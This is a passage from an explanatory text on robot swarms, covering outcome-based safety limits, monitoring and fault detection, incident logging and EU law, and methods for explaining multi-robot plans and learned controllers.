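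In the cloakroom, a blocked escape route is an emergent hazard because it can result from many robots each doing something harmless. A fault in one robot can affect its neighbours and then the whole group, and Abeywickrama and colleagues admit that the real sequence may be hard to separate into distinct causes. They therefore set limits on the outcome. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots must be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where stationary means not having moved for over ten seconds. A test can detect a violation whether the cause is a flat battery, a deadlock or something nobody thought of.

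Other limits cover faults and people. If half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. Robots must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest, but may go up to 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a trained worker. The verification method depends on the limit. A probabilistic model suits the limit on stationary robots, while a faulty wheel is easier to test in simulation or on a real robot than to describe in logic.

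Setting limits on outcomes seems the right approach for emergent behaviour because engineers do not have to foresee every cause, but they still have to foresee the outcome. If nobody had listed a blocked fire exit as a hazard, there would have been no red zone and no test of it.

Some of the cloakroom limits would also be difficult to apply. Requiring "fewer than 10%" of robots to be standing still allows none in a swarm of five, but four in a swarm of 50. Under another rule, high-impact collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally has fewer than one such collision a day, as it may, the rule would allow less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, an increase too small for any practical trial to detect.

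The evidence for the requirements themselves came from a safety engineer's review and from simulation. The simulation covered every requirement except the one requiring people to carry devices that tell the robots where they are. This gap is important because the speed limits near people may well depend on those devices. The requirements are examples, and the 2023 work did not take a swarm through the whole process.

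The later cloakroom tests supply some of the missing evidence, but only for a small part of the intended use. The requirements include safe operation with up to four objects per square metre, counting robots and boxes. The tests used five robots and three carriers, or about 0.6 objects per square metre. The physical tests also covered only the fire-exit rule, and the swarm failed it. A safety case based on this evidence could not support opening the cloakroom to the public, and it is useful to know that before deployment.

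### What it costs to make a swarm verifiable

Engineers can often make a group easier to verify by fixing the number of robots, keeping them in separate lanes or giving a central planner control. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's quickest proof was for robots that each had their own track. But people choose swarms partly because they can add robots, tolerate losing a few and work in unmapped places, and every restriction takes away some of this flexibility.

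In the fire exit example, no amount of testing would have shown that the original swarm always kept out of the red zone, because a robot on a random walk will eventually enter any part of the floor open to it. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to avoid it. This would turn a question about the group into one about a single robot. If each robot reliably turns back at the beacon, and none pushes another past it, the red zone stays clear however many robots there are. The limit of one robot in the amber zone would still depend on the group, unless the robots stayed out of that zone too.

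Keeping the robots out of both zones would close about 23% of the floor. If the frequency of meetings is inversely proportional to the space left, a rises by about 30%. In the earlier example with ten robots, the number searching would fall from 5 to about 4.3. Most operators would probably accept that reduction to keep a fire exit clear. The robots could still search the rest of the floor at random, and the operator could add more of them.

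Other restrictions limit the system more for the assurance they provide. Giving every robot a fixed lane would make collisions easier to rule out, but one broken robot could then block others that were not allowed to leave that lane. Fixing the group at five robots would make exhaustive checks more feasible, but the results might not apply to a group of six. It therefore makes sense to look first for limits that each robot can obey by itself, and to save harder group-level checks for requirements no such limit can guarantee. Some faults will still appear only in use, so the operator also needs a way to detect them while the robots are running.

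## Watching and recording what the group is doing

A perfect record of where every robot went can still leave open what kind of group it is. Suppose a camera above a laboratory floor tracks six robots driving clockwise round a circle, evenly spaced. If the circle has a radius of one metre and each robot covers one metre a second, their positions at time t are:

pᵢ(t) = (cos(iπ/3 − t), sin(iπ/3 − t)), for i = 1 to 6

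Vega and Nowzari describe four mechanisms that could produce the same circling movement. The robots could be fixed to a turntable, which makes them a single object. They could follow preset paths without reacting to one another. Each could react to the others through the one-bit rule. Or a formation controller could steer them round a chosen target and keep them evenly spaced.

An operator who only wants a ring may not care which of these is at work until something disturbs it. If someone held one robot still for a few seconds, the mechanisms should lead to different results:

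| What produces the ring | Likely result of holding one robot still |
|---|---|
| Turntable | All six robots stop. |
| Preset paths | The other five carry on, and one soon hits the robot that has stopped. |
| One-bit rule | The robot behind turns differently, which affects the next one, and the ring may re-form or break up. |
| Formation controller | The neighbours adjust their movement to restore the spacing, and the ring stays centred on its target. |

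These are predictions from the mechanisms, not experimental results. A sharper camera would reveal the turntable, but it could not show what a robot's sensor registered or which program produced the next turn. A monitor therefore needs either data from inside the robots or a test like this one. With the one-bit rule, a short log of each robot's sensor bit and turning command would be enough, because the two would always match.

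A test is useful when the observer cannot read the software, for example because another company owns the robots. But it interrupts the robots' work, and nobody should try it with cars in traffic. Accidents provide some of the same evidence without a deliberate test. If a robot stops with a flat battery, its neighbours' reactions help to show what they respond to, if somebody has recorded them.

### From tracks to a label

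Monitoring software can turn tracks into a description of the group in four steps, which are easy to follow for the six robots:

1. **Tracks.** The software collects each robot's position over time.
2. **Summary numbers.** It averages the positions to find the group's centre, which is (0, 0). Each robot moves at one metre per second, so the average speed is also one. Every robot is one metre from the centre, so the farthest and nearest distances are equal and circliness is 0.
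3. **Thresholds.** It checks that the robots are moving and that circliness is close enough to zero.
4. **Label.** Both conditions hold, so it labels the group as milling.

The label depends on how the markers work as well as on what the robots do. As printed, Vega and Nowzari's formula spaces the robots π/6 apart, which would put all six in less than half of the circle. They would still drive round the same circle at the same speed, but their average position would be 64 centimetres from the circle's centre. The nearest robot would be 41 centimetres from that average position and the farthest 104. Circliness would be about 1.5, and the software would not detect the ring.

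A marker can also look normal while a fault grows. If one robot in a fleet of 50 stops, the average speed falls by only 2%, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. Livelock is even harder to detect from average speed, because the robots keep moving and the average may not fall at all. A measure of progress, such as deliveries completed per minute, would reveal it.

A worn motor can be hard to detect even from the speed of the individual robot. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) models a worn motor as at first drawing more power to keep the robot moving at full speed. The robot slows down only when the battery can no longer supply enough power. A monitor that tracked power might therefore notice the problem earlier than one that tracked only movement.

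### Recognising a pattern from a few robots

Radio links may be too slow for every robot in a large group to report continuously. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, tested how many robots a monitor needs to hear from. They simulated 100 robots that could settle into either a flock, where all head the same way, or a torus, where they circle a common centre. They chose settings that made the two about equally likely, so the monitor could not do well by always guessing the more common one.

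Each sampled robot reported only how fast it was turning and how many neighbours it had. The monitor had learned from earlier runs how often each value occurs in each pattern. It multiplied these probabilities together and chose the pattern with the highest result:

score(pattern) = P(pattern) × Πᵢ P(neighboursᵢ | pattern) × P(turning rateᵢ | pattern)

The product runs over the sampled robots. Brown and Goodrich's figures for groups of 200 show why this works. A robot had about 19 neighbours on average in a torus (standard deviation 4) and about 47 in a flock (standard deviation 12). If these counts follow bell curves, a report of 20 neighbours is about 35 times as likely in a torus as in a flock.

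Once the pattern had settled, one robot could be enough to identify it with high accuracy. In a second model, where the torus had no large hole in the middle and the patterns looked more alike, the monitor needed repeated reports from more than ten robots. Most of its mistakes were classifying flocks as toruses. Adding a third, disorganised pattern lowered the accuracy further, partly because neither measurement shows whether the robots are heading the same way. The number of robots to sample therefore depends heavily on how distinct the possible patterns are.

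The monitor did extremely poorly after only five seconds, because the robots often formed a stretched-out flock that then turned into a torus. *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (Berger, Seversky and Brown, 2016) uses a simplified mathematical description of the group's motion to try to identify a pattern before it has settled.

Brown and Goodrich's results come from simulated groups with a short list of known patterns. Their monitor can only report a pattern from that list, even if the group is doing something new. A small sample can also easily miss a problem that affects only a few robots. If five robots out of 100 are stuck, a random sample of ten has a 58% chance of missing all of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the monitor must sample 45. An operator who hears from ten robots may therefore correctly conclude that the group is flocking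 without knowing that some robots have been left behind.

### Slow links and late reports

Combining data before sending it also saves bandwidth. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) gave people a foraging task with a simulated swarm at three levels of bandwidth. People did poorly at the lowest level but well at the medium and high levels. The medium level worked because it compressed the robots' data into useful information about the whole swarm. This is encouraging for steering a swarm, but an investigator can't later use a summary to find out what one robot did.

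Delays can be more misleading than missing data. If the robots in the one-metre ring now move at 0.25 metres per second, each is about 1.05 metres behind the next and takes 4.2 seconds to cover that distance. If one robot's report arrives 4.2 seconds late and the monitor treats it as current, that robot appears to be in the same place as the one behind it. The apparent centre of the group shifts by 17 centimetres, and circliness rises from 0 to 0.4. Vega and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 in 2023, so the software would stop classifying the group as a ring although its formation had not changed.

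If all six reports were equally late, the software would still recognise the ring, but its information would be four seconds old. A monitor can get a similarly consistent but delayed picture by timestamping every report and waiting until it has all the positions for the same moment. It can instead keep the picture current by estimating where each robot has gone since its last report, but then a robot that has broken down and gone silent will appear to keep moving.

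### Finding the faulty robot

The simplest way to find a broken robot is to have each robot regularly signal that it is working and to investigate when the signals stop. This catches a robot that has lost all power but misses the more harmful failure in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments, in which a robot whose motors had failed kept signalling and held back the others.

Robots can detect faults better by watching how their neighbours behave. In the method from *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017), each robot describes its neighbours with six yes-or-no features. These include whether a neighbour has another robot within 15 centimetres, whether it has moved far enough in the last ten seconds, and how often it changes direction. A procedure based on the immune system then treats common combinations of features as normal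 and rare ones as abnormal. Each robot decides whether a neighbour is abnormal by taking the majority result from nine seconds of observations, and the robots then vote.

Tarapore and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated e-pucks, one of them faulty. They combined seven faults, such as a dead wheel or a blocked sensor, with five tasks and ran each combination 20 times. The swarm detected almost all the faults, and the researchers describe the false-alarm rate as low. Observing for longer before deciding reduces false alarms but leaves a faulty robot undetected for longer, so the best observation time depends on which mistake is worse.

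Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, replaced the immune-style procedure with classifiers trained on examples of healthy and faulty robots. They tested the same seven faults in four tasks, 28 combinations in all. The classifiers did better than the earlier method in 17 combinations with the same yes-or-no features, and in 20 with measurements such as wheel speed and distance to the nearest robot. The comparison used a score that combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are right, giving more weight to catching faults, so readers cannot tell from it how often each kind of mistake occurred.

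The measurements helped most when the features were too crude. For example, when the group gathers, a robot whose proximity sensors never detect anything will drive right up against others, while a healthy robot keeps a small gap. Both have a neighbour within 15 centimetres, so that feature has the same value for each.

Some faults do not change how a robot moves. When the robots' task was to spread out at random, Carminati and colleagues could not detect a fault in the sensor that measures the distance and direction of neighbours, because the task did not use that sensor. A robot with this fault could pass every check and then fail as soon as the operator gave it a task that did. A brief self-test before each change of task would be a sensible precaution.

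A robot can also check itself, so that detecting a fault doesn't depend on other robots, which see it only from time to time. In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert developed a way to find which measurements best separate faulty robots from healthy ones. They considered only measurements a robot can take on board and demonstrated the method on a swarm that moves goods within a site. Choosing measurements from data should be more reliable than guessing which ones matter. However, Carminati and colleagues point out that if a robot's motors and speed sensors both fail, it may register that it is moving and classify itself as healthy.

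### Gradual wear and false alarms

Researchers usually test these methods by making a robot fail suddenly. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) criticises five earlier lines of work for this, including those of Tarapore and Lee. Real motors and sensors often get worse slowly, for example as dust builds up, so there is no clear moment at which a robot becomes faulty.

O'Keeffe's 2024 study simulated ten foraging robots and scored the condition of their parts from 1 (perfect) to 0 (complete failure). The swarm collected the most when robots went for repair at a score between 0.7 and 0.8, so O'Keeffe counted a robot as faulty at 0.75 or below. The detection method compared short recordings of each robot's speed, turning and power use with those of the other robots. More advanced versions also stored patterns that had previously triggered an alarm.

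When one robot was wearing out, the method flagged it for 64% to 86% of the time it had a motor fault and 79% to 100% of the time it had a sensor fault. These ranges cover the medians for different versions of the method and different levels of wear in the healthy robots. Motor alarms came late, at median scores of 0.40 to 0.60, but usually still in time, because robots could drive back for repair until their score fell to about 0.3.

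The median false-alarm rate was zero, but this rate measures the share of time for which a healthy robot was under suspicion, so short false alarms barely affect it. When O'Keeffe counted separate alarms instead, the most advanced version for sensor faults could produce at least as many false alarms as real ones. That count would matter more to staff who have to respond to each alarm.

Even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose a monitor checks each of 100 robots every ten seconds, and a healthy robot has a 0.1% chance of failing each check. That is 36,000 checks and about 36 false alarms an hour. If each robot breaks down once every eight hours on average, there are 12 or 13 real faults an hour, so about three in four alarms are false.

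Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut the false alarms to about one a day if the errors were independent, but would add a ten-second delay. The same unusual situation may cause both errors, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Waiting for repeated failures also makes it easier to miss a fault that comes and goes. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses such faults by comparing the data a robot receives through its usual connections with data arriving by backup routes.

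### When the majority is a poor guide

Comparing robots with one another removes the need to define normal behaviour in advance. If the whole swarm slows down on a wet floor, the standard adjusts automatically. But the method detects unusual robots, which are not always the faulty ones.

In Tarapore and colleagues' foraging task, a robot that finds a resource stops and becomes a beacon for the others. This is correct behaviour, but the robot may be the only one standing still in the open, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour could wrongly flag it as faulty. The same could happen to the only robot in a fleet that has gone to charge, or that has correctly stopped for a child while the rest drive on elsewhere. Giving the monitor each robot's current goal would prevent many of these false alarms.

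Comparing robots with one another can also flag healthy ones as faulty. In O'Keeffe's group of ten, false alarms from motor wear were rare when up to five robots were wearing out and more common when six or more were. Worn robots that behaved alike made one another look normal, so they were detected later, and the remaining healthy robots became the outliers.

If every robot has the same fault, comparison may not detect it at all. Suppose the monitor measures how far each robot's speed, xᵢ, is from the group's average, x̄:

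dᵢ = xᵢ − x̄

If a bad software update changes every robot's speed by the same amount c, the average also changes by c. Each robot's difference from the average becomes (xᵢ + c) − (x̄ + c), which is still dᵢ. More robots or more precise sensors would not help detect the fault, because it cancels out.

To detect a shared fault, the monitor needs a standard from outside the current group. Carminati and colleagues' classifiers get this standard from their training examples, and their average performance was largely unaffected as the chance of each robot being faulty rose from 10% to 90%. However, the simulated faults did not affect the messages that robots used to observe and vote on one another. A real fault in the communication board could affect both a robot's behaviour and its vote.

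The robots' behaviour can also be compared with a simulation. In a method from Millard's doctoral thesis, each robot simulates its neighbours and compares the movement it expects with what it observes. This could detect worn wheels even if every robot had them. It would not detect a mistake in the controller if the simulation ran the same faulty program, because the robots would move as predicted. Separate measures of the result, such as how many parcels arrive or how often robots enter a forbidden area, are a useful check because they do not depend on the controller being right.

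Robots under an attacker's control are harder to find than broken ones because the attacker may try to make them look normal. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given where the swarm is within the area it has to cover. These estimates help classify each robot as normal or hostile.

None of these methods is enough to detect a deadlock between healthy robots. The robotaxis that blocked one another in Austin may all have been working as their designers intended. An operator therefore needs to monitor the group's progress as well as each robot's health.

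### What belongs in a group log

When monitoring fails to prevent an incident, investigators depend on what the robots recorded. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, recommend recording each robot's battery level, sensor inputs, motor outputs and behaviour, the swarm's overall arrangement, and any operator interventions. These records would help investigators establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They want this to cover near misses too, and note that nobody has yet published work specifically on investigating swarm accidents.

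Combining the logs of separate robots can give the wrong order of events, because the robots' clocks may not agree. Suppose one robot records entering a junction at 10:00:05.0 and another at 10:00:05.5. If the first robot's clock is one second slow, it entered at 10:00:06.0, after the second robot. An investigator who trusted the logs would blame the wrong robot for failing to give way. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for cheap electronics, is wrong by 1.7 seconds after a day. Robots should therefore synchronise their clocks regularly and record the size of each correction.

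Messages provide a second check on the order of events, since a robot cannot receive a message before another has sent it. Both robots should log each message, because if only the sender does, an investigator cannot tell whether the other robot ignored a warning or never received it. In the San Francisco blackout, the times when each car asked for help, got an answer and moved off would show whether it was delayed by a shortage of staff or blocked by the car in front.

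The log also has to record which software each robot was running. Companies often install updates in stages, so two robots that look identical may follow different rules at the same time. Longo argues that explanations should be linked to records of where the data came from, which version of a model was running and what happened at the time. For a robot with a learned controller, this means keeping old versions, since a version number is of little use if nobody can run the software it refers to.

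Recording human actions matters for similar reasons. If an operator sends ten robots through a narrow door and they jam, a log of only the robots' movements could make the jam look like emergent behaviour. Longo recommends using these records for learning as well as for assigning blame, and distinguishing reasonable mistakes from incompetence or deliberate violations. Operators may be more willing to report near misses if they expect to be treated fairly.

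The right level of detail depends on how quickly things happen. Abeywickrama and colleagues recorded the robots in their simple cloakroom simulation 50 times a second but used only one record in 50, or one per second, for their formal model. At its top speed of two metres per second, a robot could cross the 50-centimetre amber zone by the fire exit in a quarter of a second, between two of the records used for the model.

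Movement data takes up little storage space. If 100 robots each save 200 bytes ten times a second, they produce about 17 gigabytes a day. Video at two megabits per second from each robot would take up over two terabytes a day. A common compromise is to overwrite video continuously and save the last few minutes when something goes wrong. In a group, however, the robot that caused a collision may not have detected anything and may overwrite its video. An alarm in one robot should therefore make nearby robots save their recordings too.

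Privacy, however, is a reason to record less. Winfield and colleagues recommend that courier robots in residential areas delete images as soon as possible after using them. If a robot kept only a list of the objects it detected, investigators could not check whether it had mistaken a person for a post. Keeping short clips of incidents under restricted access seems a reasonable balance.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

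In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would keep a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, what it did and the internal decisions that connected the two. With a record of these decisions, which a camera cannot capture, investigators could distinguish between the possible mechanisms behind the six robots' ring.

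Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the record. Longo notes that researchers have proposed tamper-evident logs. Each entry in such a log can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An owner could still recalculate all the codes, but this would be detectable if the robots had regularly sent their latest codes to an outside party. The codes show only that the record is unaltered, not that it is accurate, so if a faulty sensor recorded an occupied road as empty, the error will remain in the log.

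IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups who need information: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. A delivery robot could therefore meet a high level for investigators, who need detailed logs, and a lower one for passers-by, who mainly need to know what it is and whom to contact.

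A buyer can specify these levels in a contract, which should also state whether they apply to each robot or to the whole fleet. Investigators could still be unable to reconstruct a jam among fifty robots with excellent recorders if the robots' clocks didn't match.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. Providers must also give users instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limits and how to interpret its output.

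A robot system can be high-risk because of its use, and Longo lists emergency dispatch, the triage of emergency patients and safety components of critical infrastructure as such uses. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside body's approval. The 2024 text applied these duties from August 2026 for high-risk uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an operator has to check which dates are in force.

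A separate transparency duty has applied since August 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A talking delivery robot might need a notice, although most people would probably realise this anyway.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires machinery to keep a record of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. If a safety system's behaviour can evolve by itself, the machinery must also record data on the system's safety decisions and keep it for a year. Robotaxis mostly fall under vehicle-approval law instead of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Vehicle-approval law requires automated vehicles to have event data recorders.

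Winfield and colleagues expect robot swarms to fall within the AI Act and some to count as high-risk. This is likely for swarms with learned controllers, but less certain for those with simple controllers. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, so the one-bit controller would probably fall outside it. Emergent behaviour does not by itself trigger the Act's duty to keep logs, even though it is one of the main reasons to keep them.

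The Act's logging rules also do not specify how to combine records from different robots. If two companies' delivery robots block a pavement in an EU city, both companies could keep every log the law requires and still have unsynchronised clocks, incompatible formats and no agreement to share the data.

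## Explaining why the group behaved as it did

Accurately explaining each robot's actions may not explain what the group did. For example, complete logs from the six robots in the ring would give the true reason for every left turn without showing why the robots drove in a circle.

A full explanation covers how each robot responds to what it senses, how its actions affect the other robots, and how those effects produce the pattern. It also includes what would have changed the outcome. For the ring, the explanation is that each robot's alternating turns make it follow the one in front until the chain closes, and that a much wider field of view or a few more robots would have broken the ring.

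Explanations of real incidents can also stop at the immediate cause. During the San Francisco blackout, a stalled Waymo could have accurately logged "waiting for confirmation", but that would not explain why the wait was so long. The wait was long because requests from other cars had formed a queue, which a company would probably miss if it looked at only one car's log.

### What swarm specialists ask for

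The survey in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* asked 26 specialists to think about drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped on the way to its destination. In the other, it searched an area but failed to identify all the casualties. The specialists suggested explanations for these failures and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the fault. The researchers then counted how often each subject came up:

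| Subject | Mentions in explanations | Mentions in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (how far the robots agree) | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling (which robots do which task) | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 |

Many of the questions concerned the whole group, such as how many robots had detected a casualty or what percentage of them agreed. No single robot's log contains enough information to answer these. Some specialists also asked for comparisons, such as why one cluster of drones was better for a task than another, or what would happen if they swapped.

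The mission was imaginary, so the specialists had no logs and could only guess why the swarm was stationary. They suggested that it might be recharging as planned, avoiding obstacles or waiting for slower members. An operator might leave a recharging swarm alone but send the faster drones ahead if the slower ones were holding them back. The operator therefore needs evidence to tell which of several plausible explanations is correct.

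The counts are a rough guide to what people want. They record the number of mentions rather than the number of people, and the researchers used a questionnaire, so they couldn't ask what an unclear answer meant. About 60% of the specialists had five years' experience or less. Both scenarios also came from the same drone search, and a missed casualty naturally leads people to ask which drones agreed, whereas warehouse supervisors might put scheduling first.

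The specialists also described problems with producing explanations. Messages between robots can be late or missing, so an explanation may describe a situation that no longer exists. One specialist suggested it might be better not to show an out-of-date explanation. Others worried about how many explanations a large swarm would generate, which is partly a problem of information overload.

### Showing that a plan is free of collisions

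Centrally planned teams are easier to explain because people can examine the plan. A supervisor who has to approve the plan may first want to check that no robots will collide. A drawing of all the routes is not enough to check this, because two routes can cross safely if the robots reach the crossing at different times.

*MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) splits a plan into time segments in which no robot's path crosses another's, and draws a separate picture of each segment. It starts at the beginning of the plan and extends the segment one step at a time, starting a new one when a path would cross another already drawn in that segment. Almagor and Lahijanian had already proved that this gives the fewest possible pictures for a given plan.

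Suppose robot A passes through a junction after four seconds and robot B after nine. Their lines would cross in a single picture, so the procedure ends the first segment just before B reaches the junction. The first picture shows A's line running through the junction and B's stopping short of it. The second shows B's line running through the junction and A's line elsewhere. The supervisor can confirm from the two pictures that the robots are never at the junction together.

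The argument for this method relies on research showing that the human visual system detects crossing lines at a very early stage, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. In testing the method, the researchers measured quantities such as planning time and the number of pictures, but not how often supervisors spotted a dangerous plan. The lines also have no width, so two wide robots could touch even if their lines do not cross, though the researchers note that the method can be extended to account for the robots' shapes.

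A plan that needs 24 pictures is not much easier to check than a video. The planner can look for routes that need fewer pictures, but this takes longer. In a simulated hallway with three robots, finding a plan took about four seconds on average with no limit on pictures and about 29 seconds with a limit of one. With that limit, the planner failed to find a plan within the 100 seconds allowed in 6.5% of runs.

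*Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) presents a faster method for larger groups. When it replans one robot's route, it treats every place the other robots visit during a segment as blocked for that whole segment. For 30 robots on a grid of 33 by 33 cells, this cut the number of pictures from about 24 to six. Planning took about as long as with the standard method, but the robots' paths were longer.

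Making a plan easier to explain can therefore change what the robots do. In one of the 2020 examples, one robot originally followed another closely through a corridor. In the version with fewer pictures, it waits until the other is far ahead. A supervisor might prefer the wait because it leaves more room for error, but a warehouse manager would have to decide whether it was worth the delay.

### Why this route and not that one?

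Pictures of a plan can show that it is safe, but not why the planner chose it. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) studied what else people want to know. They interviewed four experts who worked on warehouses, mines and computer games, then gave a questionnaire to ten experts. They collected more than 20 kinds of question, such as why a robot waited so long, why one robot always went first, or why the same area kept getting congested.

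Many of the questions were contrastive, meaning they compared what happened with what the person had expected. To answer "why does this robot take path Y instead of path Z?", Brandao and colleagues' first prototype forces the robot to take Z, plans all the routes again and compares the results. If the total travel time rises from, say, 310 to 340 seconds, the prototype answers that path Z would add 30 seconds. If the total stays the same, it reports that the planner chose Y by chance.

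Another prototype looks for the lowest priority at which the robot would get path Z. This may be more useful to an engineer because it identifies a setting to change. A third looks for changes to the map, such as an added obstacle, that would make Z the best route. It works only where the robot's path does not interfere with another robot's.

These answers assume that the planner finds the best plan. The experts pointed out that most large systems use faster planners that find a good plan but not necessarily the best one, so the true answer may be that the planner missed a better plan. *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (2020) allows for this. If an engineer asks why a robot is taking a long route, one possible answer is that it doesn't need to, and the engineer is given a better route.

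A plan can also be the best solution to the wrong problem. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions such as "why is robot 2 not assigned to this task?" To answer, the system assigns robot 2 to the task and works out a new schedule and new routes. If that assignment is impossible, it gives the reason, such as that robot 2 lacks the necessary equipment or another task has to come first. Otherwise, it describes how the times would change, leaving out differences of less than about 10%.

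Suppose somebody enters robot 2's speed as 0.2 metres per second instead of 2. The system's answer might be that the task would take far longer with robot 2 because of its speed. An operator who knows the robot would realise that the figure was wrong. Schneider and colleagues tested their system with 22 people, who each checked six plans for a search-and-rescue team. The explanations made people significantly better at finding and correcting errors, which improved the team's performance.

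### Finding the event that started a jam

The experts in Brandao and colleagues' study criticised one sample explanation for being entirely about one robot, and wanted to know how its choice would affect the others. They also said that congestion often starts with one event, such as a robot blocking a path or going against traffic, that delays a second robot, which delays a third. The robot that started the jam may have driven off by the time a supervisor looks at it.

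One way to look for the core event is to replay the incident in simulation, remove one event at a time and see whether the jam still forms. Suppose one robot dropped a box, another stopped to recharge and a third took a wrong turn. If the jam fails to form only when the dropped box is removed, dropping the box is the best candidate. Some of the experts similarly suggested running many simulations at once under different conditions.

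This test can miss the cause when either of two events would have been enough to cause the jam. If two robots had each dropped a box in the same aisle, removing either box alone would still leave the aisle blocked, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The investigator would have to remove both at once. With 20 possible events, there are 190 pairs to try and over a million combinations of any size. The replay also has to be accurate enough to reproduce the original jam, which is not guaranteed when the robots' behaviour depends on small differences in timing.

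One interviewee doubted that explanations were the most urgent need for people who work alongside robots, and argued that it might be better for robots to behave as people expect, so that nobody needs to ask. This makes sense for a worker who has a second to get out of the way, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know why the same aisle keeps jamming.

### What a learned controller responds to

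A learned controller has no plan to query or short rule to read. In July 2026, Mi and colleagues proposed EEC, a method for explaining such controllers. It first works out how a robot's observations affect its own behaviour, then how that behaviour produces the group's. They applied it to their simulated predators and prey, and to the robots that fill a shape.

The first stage uses SHAP, a standard method for dividing a network's output among the features it received as input. SHAP asks how much the output changes when the network learns a feature's value. The answer can depend on what the network already knows, so SHAP takes an average over every order in which the features could arrive:

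φᵢ = Σ (over sets S without i) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and f(S) is the network's expected output given only the features in S.

Suppose a prey's expected turning rate is zero when the network has no information, 20 degrees per second when it has only the nearest predator's position, 10 when it has only the nearest fellow prey's position, and 40 when it has both. The predator's position adds 20 if it is supplied first and 30 if it is supplied second, so its contribution is the average, 25. The fellow prey's position adds 10 or 20, so its contribution is 15. The two contributions add up to the full 40.

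Mi and colleagues applied SHAP to observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps. The position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on how the prey turned. Nothing the prey observed had much effect on how hard they accelerated.

SHAP also gave a predator's east–west position a different score from its north–south position, even though the simulated space was the same in every direction. This is a reason to be cautious about SHAP. Mi and colleagues suggest the difference arose partly because the observations came from a moving herd and so were not independent samples. A high score also doesn't prove that a feature causes the behaviour.

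### Removing features to test for causes

To test for causes, Mi and colleagues removed some of the features and trained the prey again. The prey showed no coordination without relative positions, but they still lined up and moved together without information about which way their neighbours were facing. The second result is surprising, because many hand-written flocking rules make each animal copy its neighbours' direction.

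Retraining shows that prey can learn to herd without knowing which way their neighbours face, but the original prey may still have used that information when they had it. To find out whether a particular robot used it, an investigator would have to hide it from the robot's original controller without retraining the controller.

The researchers fixed acceleration at its maximum while the trained prey were moving, and the prey still formed compact groups. This is good evidence that herding depends on how the prey turn rather than how they speed up.

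### Mapping a robot's response across the floor

The second stage of EEC links individual behaviour to the group's. Mi and colleagues freeze the simulation and add a virtual robot that the others cannot detect. They place it at successive points, work out what it would observe at each, and record the network's output. This maps how a robot would respond at every position, given where the others are.

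For the prey, the map changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. The diagram divides the floor into one area for each predator, containing all the points closer to that predator than to any other.

The boundaries help explain why the prey gather even though they are not rewarded for it. Prey on either side of a boundary turn away from the predator on that side, which takes them towards the boundary. Prey escaping the same predators therefore end up in the same place. The herd seems to form more because of this shared response than because of any attraction between the prey.

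This explanation also implies that the herd should move to the new boundary if the predators move. The researchers held the predators still, let them hunt for a while and then stopped them again. The prey followed the boundary as it moved and settled close to it again within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. The prey strayed further and took longer to return when the predators were twice as fast as them.

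The explanation does not cover everything the prey did. They also flocked when there were no predators, and therefore no boundary to gather on. In the walled arena, the researchers made each prey perceive the nearest predator at the prey's own position, so that it could not use the predator's location to decide which way to turn. The prey still swirled, which suggests that avoiding the walls was enough to produce that pattern.

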